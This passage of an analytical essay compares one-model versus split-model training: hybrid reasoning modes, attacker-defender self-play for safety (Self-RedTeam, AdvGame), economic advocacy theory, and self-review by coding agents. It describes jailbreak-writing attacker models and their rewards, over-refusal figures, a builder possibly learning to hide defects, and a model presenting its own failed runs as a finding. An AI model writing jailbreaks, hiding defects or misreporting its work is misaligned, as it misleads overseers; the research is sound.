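where **h** is the layer's input, **h**′ is its output and *m* is the mode. The modes' gradients can still conflict in the attention, but no longer in the feed-forward blocks. The model needs about 1.67 times as much storage as an ordinary one, compared with twice as much for two separate models. It takes no more computation per token, because only one block runs at a time.

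A fixed rule chooses the block, so the model can't select the wrong mode. It could still reason at length in direct mode if the shared attention or the direct blocks' training examples caused it to.

Wang and colleagues compared this design with an ordinary hybrid that used their earlier two-phase recipe. Both started from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-2507 Instruct model and, according to the paper, had the same training data. The table shows the results in direct mode. GPQA-Diamond is a test of graduate-level science.

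| Test | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, Path-Lock | Tokens, ordinary | Tokens, Path-Lock | Reflective words per answer, ordinary | Reflective words per answer, Path-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 35.33% | 44.67% | 8,665 | 4,101 | 6.01 | 0.35 |
| MATH500 | 83.28% | 82.36% | 1,040 | 702 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 45.96% | 45.86% | 2,514 | 736 | 5.34 | 0.23 |
| MMLU-STEM | 86.71% | 86.61% | 264 | 180 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

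Answers became shorter on all four tests, but accuracy rose only on AIME, by 9.3 points, or about three of the 30 problems. On the other three tests, accuracy fell by 0.1 to 0.9 points. Accuracy in thinking mode on AIME hardly changed (61.33%, compared with 60.00% for the ordinary hybrid).

On AIME, the direct answers became both shorter and more accurate, whereas in the earlier experiments direct mode usually gained accuracy by reasoning more. Separate blocks may have let the model learn a more efficient style for direct answers, although 4,101 tokens is still long for one.

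Accuracy also depended heavily on the training examples. When the researchers replaced the direct-answer examples with much more condensed ones, Path-Lock Expert's accuracy on AIME in direct mode fell from 40.0% to 3.3%. They present this as evidence that the design's benefits don't come from copying the style of the larger model that wrote the original examples. The drop also shows that separate blocks can't make a direct mode accurate if its training examples leave out too much of the working.

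In a further experiment, the researchers compared one Path-Lock model, which has both modes, with two specialists, one for thinking and one for direct answers. They trained all three from the same untuned 4-billion-parameter model on matched data. In each mode, the Path-Lock model scored within 2 points of the relevant specialist on both maths tests and 3 to 4 points higher on GPQA-Diamond. On MATH500, its direct answers were about as short as the direct specialist's (368 and 358 tokens).

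Two modes can therefore share attention with little loss in performance. The experiment did not include an ordinary hybrid trained from the same starting point, so it can't show whether the separate feed-forward blocks were necessary.

### What the return to one model shows

The figures in *Path-Lock Expert* also allow a rough comparison between the direct mode of the original Qwen3-4B and the separate Instruct model that followed it.

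| Test | Qwen3-4B, direct mode | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 20.7%, 4,636 tokens | 63.3%, 9,932 tokens |
| MATH500 | 82.2%, 1,004 tokens | 94.5%, 1,813 tokens |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.8%, 1,504 tokens | 42.3%, 445 tokens |
| MMLU-STEM | 84.5%, 612 tokens | 87.5%, 296 tokens |

The separate direct-answer model gave shorter answers on the two knowledge tests. On AIME, a hard maths test, it reasoned at such length in its visible answers that it did about as well as the original Qwen3-4B in thinking mode (61.7%, with 11,596 tokens).

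The table can't isolate the effect of the split, because Qwen also changed the training between the two releases. The lengths are also uncertain, because another table in the same paper lists an average of 12,506 tokens for the original model's direct answers on AIME.

Using separate models also doesn't guarantee that thinking will stay within limits. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found that the thinking versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B sometimes reasoned until they ran out of tokens and never answered. The report suggests that the smallest models may have had too little reinforcement learning on their own answers. If so, the training method caused the problem, not the presence of a second mode.

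Qwen released its Qwen3.5 models with both modes after trying separate models, which is some evidence against a permanent need for separation. It doesn't show that interference has disappeared, because Qwen's page for the largest model gives only one set of scores, without separate results for direct mode or a comparison with a thinking-only or direct-only version. Qwen may have found better ways to combine the data, or it may have accepted some leakage in return for simpler products. The Qwen3 report had already given the cost and complexity of running separate models as a reason to combine them.

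The software company should therefore measure control as well as accuracy. Someone who looked only at the hybrid's MATH500 accuracy would conclude that sharing had improved the direct mode, and would miss that its answers had become seven times as long.

Building and reviewing may also be harder to combine than thinking and direct modes. Thinking and direct modes aim for the same correct answer and differ mainly in how much reasoning they should use to reach it, so reasoning that leaks into direct answers often helps. A builder's habit of defending its code would be much less useful to a reviewer.

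## An attacker and a defender in one model

Qwen's two modes both aim for the correct answer, but some safety training gives one model two roles with opposite goals. The attacker writes jailbreaks, prompts meant to get a language model to do what it should refuse, and the defender has to respond to them properly. The attacker earns a reward when the defender fails.

Two papers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning differ on whether the attacker and defender share weights. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-RedTeam, which trains one set of weights for both roles. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) introduced AdvGame, which trains a separate model for each. AdvGame usually produced the safer defender, but the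 methods differ in so many other ways that we can't tell from the results whether separate weights were the reason.

### The game in Self-RedTeam

Developers often collect attacks that work on a model and then train the model to resist them. Liu and colleagues argue that this always leaves the defender one step behind, so they train both roles at once. Each game has four steps:

1. A program picks a request that is either harmful or harmless but similar in form to a harmful one.
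2. The model receives the attacker's instructions and rewrites the request. It should keep a harmful request harmful and a harmless one harmless.
3. The same model receives the defender's instructions and answers the rewritten request.
4. A second model, WildGuard, judges whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal.

Each role reasons privately before it writes. Half of the requests skip the second step, so the defender also practises on plain ones.

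The defender gets one reward for avoiding harm and another for refusing only when it should:

| Request | Defender's answer | Harm reward | Refusal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | + | + |
| Harmful | Harmless answer that isn't a refusal | + | − |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | − | − |
| Harmless | Harmless answer that isn't a refusal | + | + |
| Harmless | Refusal | + | − |

The attacker gets the same rewards with the signs reversed. Both roles also get a smaller reward for following the required format, and the attacker gets another for preserving the intent of the original request.

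Without the harmless requests, the defender could win every game by refusing everything. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that this useless strategy is optimal when only safety counts and refusals are always safe.

The opposed rewards add up to zero in every game, so a model rewarded for the total would learn nothing from them. Self-RedTeam instead applies each role's reward only to the text written in that role. It also adjusts the rewards separately for each role, which is called *role-specific normalisation*:

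adjusted reward = (reward − role's average) / role's standard deviation

Suppose the defender wins three games out of four. Its rewards are 1, 1, 1 and −1, and the attacker's are −1, −1, −1 and 1. Used directly, these would make most of the defender's text more likely and most of the attacker's text less likely. The defender's average is 0.5 and its standard deviation is about 0.87, so after the adjustment each win counts as 0.58 and the loss as −1.73. For the attacker, each failure counts as −0.58 and the one success as 1.73. Each role now learns from what went better or worse than its own average. Liu and colleagues found this critical for training one model on opposite rewards. (The full calculation also includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model.)

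They also prove that the defender would be safe, as defined by the judge, if the game reached a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither role could do better by changing only its own strategy. If some request still drew an unsafe answer, the attacker could send it every time, and the defender would then do better by refusing everything. The proof doesn't show that training ever reaches an equilibrium. It also treats the attacker and the defender as two separate strategies, so it is an argument for training them against each other, but not for putting them in one model.

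### Gains over training only the defender

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training the same model only as a defender on a fixed set of prompts. In the versions below, both kinds of training also included 30,000 examples of ordinary helpful answers. WildJailbreak measures *attack success*, the share of disguised harmful requests that get a harmful answer, so lower is better. The AlpacaEval figures are win rates against GPT-4o.

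| Model | WildJailbreak, original | WildJailbreak, defender only | WildJailbreak, self-play | AlpacaEval, original | AlpacaEval, defender only | AlpacaEval, self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% | 65.5% | 53.9% | 21.1% | 22.0% | 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 56.6% | 48.9% | 33.4% | 35.6% | 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% | 36.9% | 35.5% | 38.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 25.9% | 21.4% | 24.7% | 22.6% | 21.4% |

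Self-play beat defender-only training on WildJailbreak for all four models, but the training requests came from the same dataset. Results were less consistent on HarmBench, another set of disguised harmful requests. Self-play lowered attack success from 8.4% to 6.4% on the largest Qwen model, but it was slightly worse than defender-only training on Qwen2.5-7B (16.1% vs. 15.9%) and Llama (14.4% vs. 13.7%).

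The Qwen models remained as helpful as before or improved slightly, while Llama's win rate fell by 3.3 points. Defender-only training lowered it by 2.1 points, so most of Llama's loss would have happened without an attacker. When training left out the helpful examples, Qwen2.5-14B's win rate fell from 36.9% to 22.5% with defender-only training and to 21.0% with self-play, so the attacker's role added little to the loss. Llama's win rate fell from 24.7% to 21.9% with defender-only training and to 17.7% with self-play, so the attacker's role added more than half of the loss.

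Llama was also more likely to refuse harmless requests. After self-play without private reasoning, it accepted only 52.8% of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak that look like attacks, compared with 85.2% after self-play with private reasoning.

Liu and colleagues did not test a version in which two separate models learn together, so their results show the value of a learning attacker but not the effect of sharing weights with it. The main practical advantage of sharing weights is that there is no second model to store and train. Self-play took 44% to 48% longer than defender-only training but needed no extra GPU memory.

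### The case against shared weights

Paulus and colleagues accept that it makes sense for one model to play both roles when the roles help each other, as when a teacher sets problems for a student. *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024) describes an earlier method in which one model played both sides of a word game to improve its reasoning. Paulus and colleagues say that in safety training, shared weights can entangle the two objectives, let one role's gradients affect the other, and limit the variety of attacks. The attacker might also learn to refuse to write attacks.

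That last problem is realistic. The ordinary Llama-3.1-8B refused to write attacks, so Paulus and colleagues used a version with refusals removed as their Llama attacker. Their Qwen attacker needed no such change. However, opposite rewards don't necessarily produce conflicting gradients, because they apply to different text.

Paulus and colleagues also argue that a model that can be prompted to write harmful attacks is "necessarily" unsafe as a defender. An attack prompt is itself a harmful output. If the finished defender can still write one, a user might get it to do so by imitating the attacker's instructions.

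But a model that can write attacks need not write them for anyone who asks. Training could teach it to write attacks only under the developer's instructions, although the research on system prompts shows that models don't reliably distinguish a developer's instructions from a user's. A separate defender also starts with some ability to attack. In AdvGame's Qwen experiments, the attacker and the defender began as the same model, so the defender had whatever skill the attacker started with.

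The argument also doesn't imply that learning to attack makes a model more likely to answer other harmful requests. Self-RedTeam's models became less likely to answer them. Practice at writing attacks might help a model recognise attacks.

With separate models, a company can release the defender and keep the attacker private, which limits who can use what the attacker learned. The company still has to keep the attacker secure. Paulus and colleagues recommend controlled settings for attackers like theirs because these attackers also work against other models.

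### AdvGame and Self-RedTeam compared

AdvGame changes the attacker's rewards as well as the number of models. It rewards the attacker for drawing out a specific wrong response, instead of simply reversing the defender's reward. On a harmful request, the defender is rewarded for steering the conversation somewhere safe, and the attacker is rewarded if the defender complies. On a harmless request, the defender is rewarded for complying, and the attacker is rewarded if the defender holds back. Paulus and colleagues say that reversing the defender's reward would let the attacker win by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither a good answer nor a good refusal. This criticism applies only partly to Self-RedTeam. If its judge labelled gibberish as neither harmful nor a refusal, the defender would lose one of its two rewards on a harmful request and neither on a harmless one.

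AdvGame's judge also picks the better of two answers instead of judging each one alone. During training, each model generates text using a running average of its recent weights, which makes learning more stable.

Paulus and colleagues tested both methods themselves. For Qwen2.5-7B, they used the model that Liu and colleagues released, and for Llama-3.1-8B, they trained a new model with the published code. AdvGame-GRPO is a variant that scores each answer separately and uses the current weights instead of the running average. All figures are percentages, and lower is better in the first four rows.

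| Test | Qwen, original | Qwen, Self-RedTeam | Qwen, AdvGame | Qwen, AdvGame-GRPO | Llama, original | Llama, Self-RedTeam | Llama, AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, disguised requests | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 14.9 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 22.3 | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| DAN, a third jailbreak test | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 31.7 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
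| HarmBench, plain requests | 11.9 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 8.4 | 15.3 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Harmless requests accepted, WildJailbreak | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 93.6 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |
| Harmless requests accepted, XSTest | 82.4 | 82.8 | 81.2 | 85.2 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 88.0 |
| Arena-Hard, helpfulness | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 51.5 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |
| AlpacaEval, helpfulness | 29.9 | 28.6 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 29.9 | 13.1 | 32.8 |

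AdvGame was much safer than Self-RedTeam on most tests and often more helpful. But it did worse on DAN with Llama, accepted fewer of WildJailbreak's harmless requests with both models, and scored slightly lower on AlpacaEval with Qwen. Paulus and colleagues also tried three methods that adapt their attacks to the model. With Qwen, AdvGame resisted two of them far better than Self-RedTeam did (7.2% attack success versus 37.2%, and 10.0% versus 40.3%) but the third slightly less well (25.3% versus 23.4%).

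The Llama comparison may be unfair to Self-RedTeam. The new model accepted only 72.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, while Liu and colleagues reported 93.6% for theirs. Its AlpacaEval score was less than half the original model's, while Liu and colleagues' score fell by only about an eighth. The two papers used different judges, but gaps this large suggest that the new training run didn't reproduce the original well.

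### Why the comparison doesn't isolate sharing

Paulus and colleagues also removed parts of AdvGame one at a time on Qwen, always keeping two separate models:

| Version | HarmBench, disguised requests | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Attacker doesn't learn to attack better | 5.1% | 16.6% |
| Judge scores each answer alone | 14.1% | 30.8% |
| No running average | 19.9% | 49.5% |
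| Self-RedTeam, for comparison | 16.8% | 41.1% |

Without the running average, AdvGame did worse than Self-RedTeam on both tests, even though it still had separate models, swapped rewards and the pairwise judge. Separate weights were therefore not enough to make the defender safer. AdvGame kept most of its advantage when the attacker stopped improving, so a better attacker can't be the main reason for it.

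AdvGame-GRPO is the closest match to Self-RedTeam, because it lacks both the pairwise judge and the running average. On HarmBench's disguised requests, the attack success rate was 14.9% for AdvGame-GRPO and 16.8% for Self-RedTeam. If the test contained the 1,500 prompts that Liu and colleagues describe, the difference is about 28 prompts, which could easily be chance. On WildJailbreak the rates were much further apart, at 22.3% for AdvGame-GRPO and 41.1% for Self-RedTeam.

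Several differences besides sharing could explain the WildJailbreak result:

- AdvGame-GRPO swaps the attacker's rewards, while Self-RedTeam reverses them.
- Its judge is a general model with 32 billion parameters that prefers a helpful change of subject to a flat refusal. Self-RedTeam uses WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter safety classifier that rewards refusals.
- Its attacker rewrites every request, while Self-RedTeam leaves half of them unchanged.
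- Self-RedTeam's defender reasons privately before answering, and its training can include examples of ordinary helpful answers.
- Paulus and colleagues allowed up to 48 hours on 16 GPUs for each run. Self-RedTeam's runs took about two to four hours on four GPUs of the same type.

The third difference might also help explain why AdvGame-GRPO did worse than Self-RedTeam on plain harmful requests (8.4% attack success on HarmBench, compared with 3.8%), since its defender was never trained on them. Some of AdvGame-GRPO's safety may come from refusing more requests. With Qwen, it accepted 93.6% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, compared with 98.4% for Self-RedTeam. With Llama, it cut attack success on WildJailbreak to 1.5% but accepted only 45.6% of the harmless requests.

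### Splitting a shared model in two

A third paper comes closer to a direct test and favours sharing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, published in January, also trained one model to attack and defend. A judge scored each answer from 1 (a refusal or safe redirection) to 5 (full compliance with a harmful request), and the program turned the score into rewards that always add up to 1:

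attacker's reward = (score − 1) / 4

defender's reward = (5 − score) / 4

The method also stores cases in which either role failed and returns to them later, with priority for the hardest and least practised.

In one test, the researchers split the attacker and the defender into two models that still trained against each other. Averaging their results over six attack methods gives these rates of attack success:

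| Starting model | One shared model | Two models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 6.2% |
| Llama3-8B | 2.1% | 5.9% |
| Mistral3-8B | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 6.5% | 11.3% |

The split version did worse in all 24 combinations of model and attack method. If learning to attack made a defender unsafe, we would expect the split version to do better. Wang and colleagues argue that a single model is better at finding and correcting its own weaknesses.

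The paper doesn't report how helpful the split models were or how often they refused harmless requests. The training used only harmful goals, so the rewards didn't discourage a defender from refusing more. That might partly explain why the shared model is safer. In an over-refusal test with Qwen, the shared model refused 25.3% of safe requests, less than with the other defences tested, but the paper gives no figure for the original model. The shared model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 79.5% to 72.6%. The description of the experiment also doesn't say how the researchers divided the training budget between the two models.

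La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, reached the opposite conclusion with a partly shared design. They froze the original model and gave each role its own *adapter*, a small set of extra trainable weights. Across three sizes of Qwen2.5, this made the defender safer than ordinary self-play did, without weakening its reasoning. However, separating the roles may not have been the only cause of the improvement, because adapters also leave far fewer weights to train, which limits how much training can damage the original model.

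In *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI describes training an attacker model against several separate defender models at once. The attacker started from an internal model trained only to be helpful and the defenders from a smaller model in the GPT-5 series, which would not have been possible with a single shared model.

### An experiment that would settle it

A fair test would give every version the same starting model, rewards, judge, sampling method and requests. It would also need to separate two possible effects of sharing. Learning to attack might change the defender's weights for the worse, or a shared model might write weaker attacks and so give the defender less useful practice. Three versions would tell these apart:

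| Version | Source of the defender's training prompts | Invented attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | The same model, acting as attacker | 20% |
| Recorded | A separate defender trains on the prompts saved from the shared run | 17% |
| Separate | A separate attacker | 12% |

In this example, the first two versions saw the same prompts, so the 3-point drop in the defender's score can be attributed to learning to attack. The other 5 points come from the difference in the attacks. But the recorded attacks were aimed at the shared model's weaknesses, so they might be less useful to a different defender, and the 3 points could understate the harm from learning to attack.

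The researchers would run each version with several random seeds and measure attack success on prompts that none of the models had seen in training. The game's own scores would be a poor measure, since a defender may win more often only because its attacker is weak. The researchers would also compare the versions at the same rate of accepting harmless requests, for example by adjusting the refusal reward, so that no version could look safer just by refusing more. One comparison would give each role the same number of training steps, and another would give each version the same total compute.

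To test the claim that a model able to attack is unsafe as a defender, the researchers would ask each finished defender, in an ordinary user message, to write attacks on another model. They would record how often it agreed and how often the attacks worked. They would also test the original model, since it may already have some of this ability. If the shared defender wrote many more successful attacks than the recorded one, the attacker's skill would have carried over to the defender's role.

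The software company could run a similar test if it trained its builder and reviewer against each other. A builder rewarded for passing review might learn to hide defects. The company could then check whether a reviewer with the same weights had become better at finding them or more likely to let them through.

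## An agent that writes and reviews its own work

A coding agent that reviews its own work has to look for evidence that the code is ready and evidence that it isn't. Economists have studied a similar problem in courts and governments, where people gather arguments for and against a decision. Their theory explains why hiring two advocates with opposite goals can cost less than hiring one impartial investigator. But the theory is about people who work for pay, and only experiments can show whether language models also do better when separate agents take the two roles.

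### One investigator or two advocates

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) introduced the best-known model of this problem, and *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) gives a compact version. A decision maker can move in either of two directions or keep the status quo. Suppose the software company must decide whether to release a feature early, late or on the planned date. Waiting customers would be a reason to release early, and a serious defect a reason to release late.

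Each kind of reason exists with probability α. Searching for it takes the investigator effort *K* and finds it with probability *q* if it exists, so a search succeeds with probability *x* = α*q*. If the company receives only one kind of evidence, it moves the date in the direction that evidence supports. If it receives both kinds or neither, it keeps the planned date.

The company can't observe effort or write an enforceable contract that depends on the evidence, so pay can depend only on the decision. This is a problem when a single investigator is supposed to search on both sides, because evidence on both sides cancels out and leads to the same decision, and the same pay, as finding nothing.

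Suppose each search succeeds with probability 0.4, and the investigator earns a bonus *w* if the date changes:

| Searches | Chance that the date changes |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| One | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48 |

The second search costs *K* but raises the chance of a bonus *w* by only 0.08. It is worth doing if 0.08*w* ≥ *K*, so the bonus must be at least 12.5*K*.

Now suppose the company hires two advocates. One earns a bonus only if the release is early, and the other only if it is late. When both search, each wins if its own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. An advocate who doesn't search can't win, so a bonus of *K*/0.24, or about 4.2*K*, is enough.

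For any *x*, the smallest sufficient bonuses are

single investigator: *K* / [*x*(1 − 2*x*)]

each advocate: *K* / [*x*(1 − *x*)]

The next table adds the company's expected total payment for both searches, which cost 2*K* in effort.

| Chance that a search succeeds | Bonus, investigator | Bonus, each advocate | Expected total, investigator | Expected total, advocates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 12.5*K* | 11.1*K* | 2.25*K* | 2*K* |
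| 0.25 | 8*K* | 5.3*K* | 3*K* | 2*K* |
| 0.40 | 12.5*K* | 4.2*K* | 6*K* | 2*K* |
| 0.50 | No bonus is enough | 4*K* | – | 2*K* |

Advocates therefore save very little when searches rarely succeed. When at least half of searches succeed, a second search no longer raises the single investigator's chance of a bonus, so no bonus can make that search worthwhile.

These figures assume that the investigator commits to both searches before seeing any results. An investigator who can stop halfway is even harder to motivate, because after finding a serious defect they are sure of a bonus, and looking for reasons to release early can only put it at risk.

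The model also assumes that the investigators care only about expected pay and effort, that pay can't be negative, and that nobody can forge evidence.

### Advocates who hide evidence

The main objection to advocates is that they have a reason to hide evidence that helps the other side. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, study an adviser who wants the same outcome as the decision maker but starts with a different opinion about the facts. The further apart their opinions are, the harder the adviser works to find evidence, but the less of it the adviser reveals.

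Beniers and colleagues reply that if evidence takes effort to find, advocates will look only for the kind they want to present, so they will have no unfavorable evidence to hide. The opposing advocate will look for that evidence instead.

The reply is weaker when the same search can find evidence both for and against the work. For example, a builder that runs tests to show its feature works will also see any that fail.

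A single investigator, like two advocates, can have a reason to hide evidence. In the example, an investigator with evidence on both sides could hide half of it and collect the bonus. The investigator would then earn a bonus from two searches with probability 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, instead of 0.48. A bonus of 4.2*K* would be enough to get both searches done, but in 16% of cases the company would move the date after seeing only half the evidence.

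### A reviewer who goes second

In code review, the reviewer starts after the builder has finished. Beniers and colleagues show that working in this order can save a company money. When two advocates search at the same time over a longer period, one may find evidence early. The other then has no reason to continue unless the company offers a reward for keeping the status quo. That reward costs the company more because an advocate can sometimes collect it without doing any work.

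If the advocates take turns, the company can set the second one's bonus after seeing what the first one found. If the first advocate found a reason to release early, the second earns *K*/*x* for evidence that moves the decision back to the planned date. If the first found nothing, the second earns *K*/*x* for evidence that delays the release. With *x* = 0.4, this bonus is 2.5*K*, compared with about 4.2*K* for the first advocate. But the decision takes longer or the advocates search less. Government budgets often work this way, with ministries arguing for money first and the finance ministry then looking for cuts.

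A company could reward a reviewing model in the same way, for overturning the builder's work. But the result holds only if nobody can forge evidence, and models often report defects that don't exist. A reviewer with this reward might learn to report more of them, so the company would have to check each report.

### Work that is hard to measure

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs that combine several tasks. If an employer can measure only some of the tasks, bonuses for those draw effort away from the rest. Building and reviewing could differ in this way, since it is easy to count finished features but hard to count the defects a reviewer missed.

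In the simplest case, the company measures building exactly and can't measure reviewing at all. The best bonus for an extra hour of building is then

bonus = *B* − *sR*

where *B* is the value of another hour of building, *R* is the value of another hour of reviewing, and *s* is how many hours of reviewing the worker gives up for each extra hour of building. If *B* is $100, *R* is $80 and *s* is 1, the best bonus is only $20. If somebody else does the reviewing, the company can pay the builder the full $100 without harming the reviews. The reviewer gets a fixed wage, and the model assumes that people will do some work without a bonus.

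Holmström and Milgrom conclude that employers should put easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks in separate jobs.

### How much of this applies to models

A language model's closest equivalent to a wage is the reward that adjusts its weights in training. A developer can multiply that reward by ten at no cost, so the saving from 12.5*K* to 4.2*K* has no direct counterpart.

The case where no bonus is enough could still matter, because a model rewarded in training only when its evidence changed a decision might learn to stop at the first piece of evidence it found. But the developer could reward the evidence instead, for example by planting defects in code and counting how many the model finds. If the company in the example could pay 2.5*K* for each genuine piece of evidence, one investigator would do both searches, and the company would pay only for the effort. *Partisan Advocates*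 also analyses contracts that depend on the information provided, and concludes that agents who favour one side cost less to hire than impartial ones, but a company that runs a model doesn't have to persuade it to take the job.

Holmström and Milgrom's problem could arise in an agent with a limited number of tokens, since it might spend nearly all of them on building. A program could prevent that by reserving some tokens for review mode.

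Both theories therefore support separate rewards or budgets, which a single model can have. Self-RedTeam, for example, gave one set of weights opposite rewards for attacking and defending. Neither theory covers a reviewer that tries hard but can't see the mistake.

### Models that prefer their own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tests models on tasks from its own daily work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported in November that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any of these tasks. The models also preferred their own output to better human work.

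A model that prefers its own work isn't biased if that work is better, so this finding is stronger because the human work was better. But the models may have been favouring AI-written text in general, in which case a reviewer model from another company could have the same bias.

In an earlier round of Epoch's tests, GPT-6 Astra misjudged its own work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). It ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A fresh reviewer might have recognised the mistake, but Epoch's summary doesn't say whether this was tested.

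Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

Missing a defect in your own work is a separate problem from preferring that work to someone else's. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) describes a study by Tsui of 14 open models that don't reason before they answer. On average, the models failed to correct 64.5% of errors in their own output, although they could correct the same errors when the text came from outside.

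The weights are the same in both cases, so these models had the knowledge to correct the error. They failed because it appeared as their own earlier output. This is a reason to show the reviewer the work as outside text, which doesn't require a different model. Models that reason before answering may be less prone to the problem.

### Review in the same session or a fresh one

Song tested this directly. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work, divided equally between code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Song planted five errors in each one. The same model then reviewed them in four ways:

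| Review | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Same session, second pass | The conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| New session with the request | The original request and the work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| New session | The work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |

*Precision* is the share of reported problems that matched a planted error, and *recall* is the share of planted errors that the reviewer found. *F1* combines the two:

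F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

(Song calculated F1 for each review and then averaged, so the last column doesn't follow exactly from the other two.)

The fresh review did significantly better than a second pass in the same session (*p* = 0.004), but not significantly better than a single review in the same session (*p* = 0.26) or a fresh review that included the request (*p* = 0.057).

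In the paper's first version, Song reported that the fresh review beat all three alternatives, based on the first of three runs. It scored 37.2% in that run but 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two, and didn't come first in either. Song later excluded one of the same-session runs because its records might not contain the model's unedited output. The conclusion depends heavily on this exclusion, because all three differences would be significant with that run included.

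The results suggest that asking for another look in the same session is a poor use of a second review. The second pass had lower precision than the first, perhaps because the model added more complaints instead of rechecking the ones it had made. The results don't show that a company should always clear the context before a review. The instructions for the second pass and the fresh review were also in different languages, which might explain part of the gap between them.

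Even the fresh review reported an average of 4.5 problems, of which only 1.4 matched a planted error. Some of the other 3.1 could have been real flaws that nobody planted, or correct findings that the automatic matching missed. The rest would be false alarms, which can't occur in the economic model because it assumes that nobody can forge evidence.

The errors were planted rather than made by the model while writing, so the experiment also can't show what matters most about self-review here, which is whether a model overlooks the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

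### A builder that kept checking the same thing

Starting a fresh session can also help an agent notice what it has neglected. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol rebuild existing software and measured its progress with hidden tests. On a project called delta, the researchers stopped the agent after 8.2 hours, then either resumed the session or started fresh sessions with the same code.

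In the resumed session, the agent had set itself the narrow goal of getting syntax highlighting (the colouring of code) right. Over the next hour, 52 of its 55 comparisons repeated earlier ones, and it passed no more hidden tests than before. It was passing 776 of 949, and only one of the 173 failures involved highlighting programming languages.

The fresh sessions read the notes and the manual, then wrote new comparisons.

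| First hour after the restart | Resumed session | Fresh session 1 | Fresh session 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features compared | 6 | 37 | 22 |
| Functions changed | 7 | 23 | 26 |
| Hidden tests gained | 0 | 19 | 48 |

All three sessions used the same model and started from the same code, so the difference must come from the conversation or from chance. The resumed session summarised its context 2.5 minutes after the restart, but the narrowing had already begun by then.

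On two other projects, the resumed session kept improving, and the fresh session led early on by only about half a point, so a fresh context helped most when the old session had got stuck. The agents were builders checking their own work, not reviewers giving a verdict, but a reviewer that had inherited the session on delta might also have spent its time on highlighting.

### Review by a different model

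Two copies of a model can find different defects, because a model's output varies from one run to the next. But some defects may be invisible to every copy. To see why that matters, suppose a program has 100 defects. A model can never detect 30 of them and has a 50% chance of finding each of the others in any one review. After *n* reviews, it will have found

70 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ)

on average. That is 35 after one review, 52.5 after two and almost 70 after ten. A second model might be equally good but have unrelated blind spots. One review by each model would find about 58 defects, and five by each would find about 90. In this invented case, using a different model adds only about 5 defects when the company pays for two reviews, but 20 when it pays for ten.

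Real models' mistakes are correlated. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more correlated errors.

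Song also had other models review the 30 pieces of work from the earlier experiment. The best of them, GPT-5.4, did not differ significantly in F1 from Claude in a fresh session. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored lower than Claude did even when Claude reviewed in the original session, so using a model from a different developer did not by itself make up for a weaker reviewer.

The two stronger reviewers found partly different errors, and using both had a clearer benefit. One fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by Claude (*p* = 0.006). But the pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement might come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. The reviewers also ran in different programs with different system instructions.

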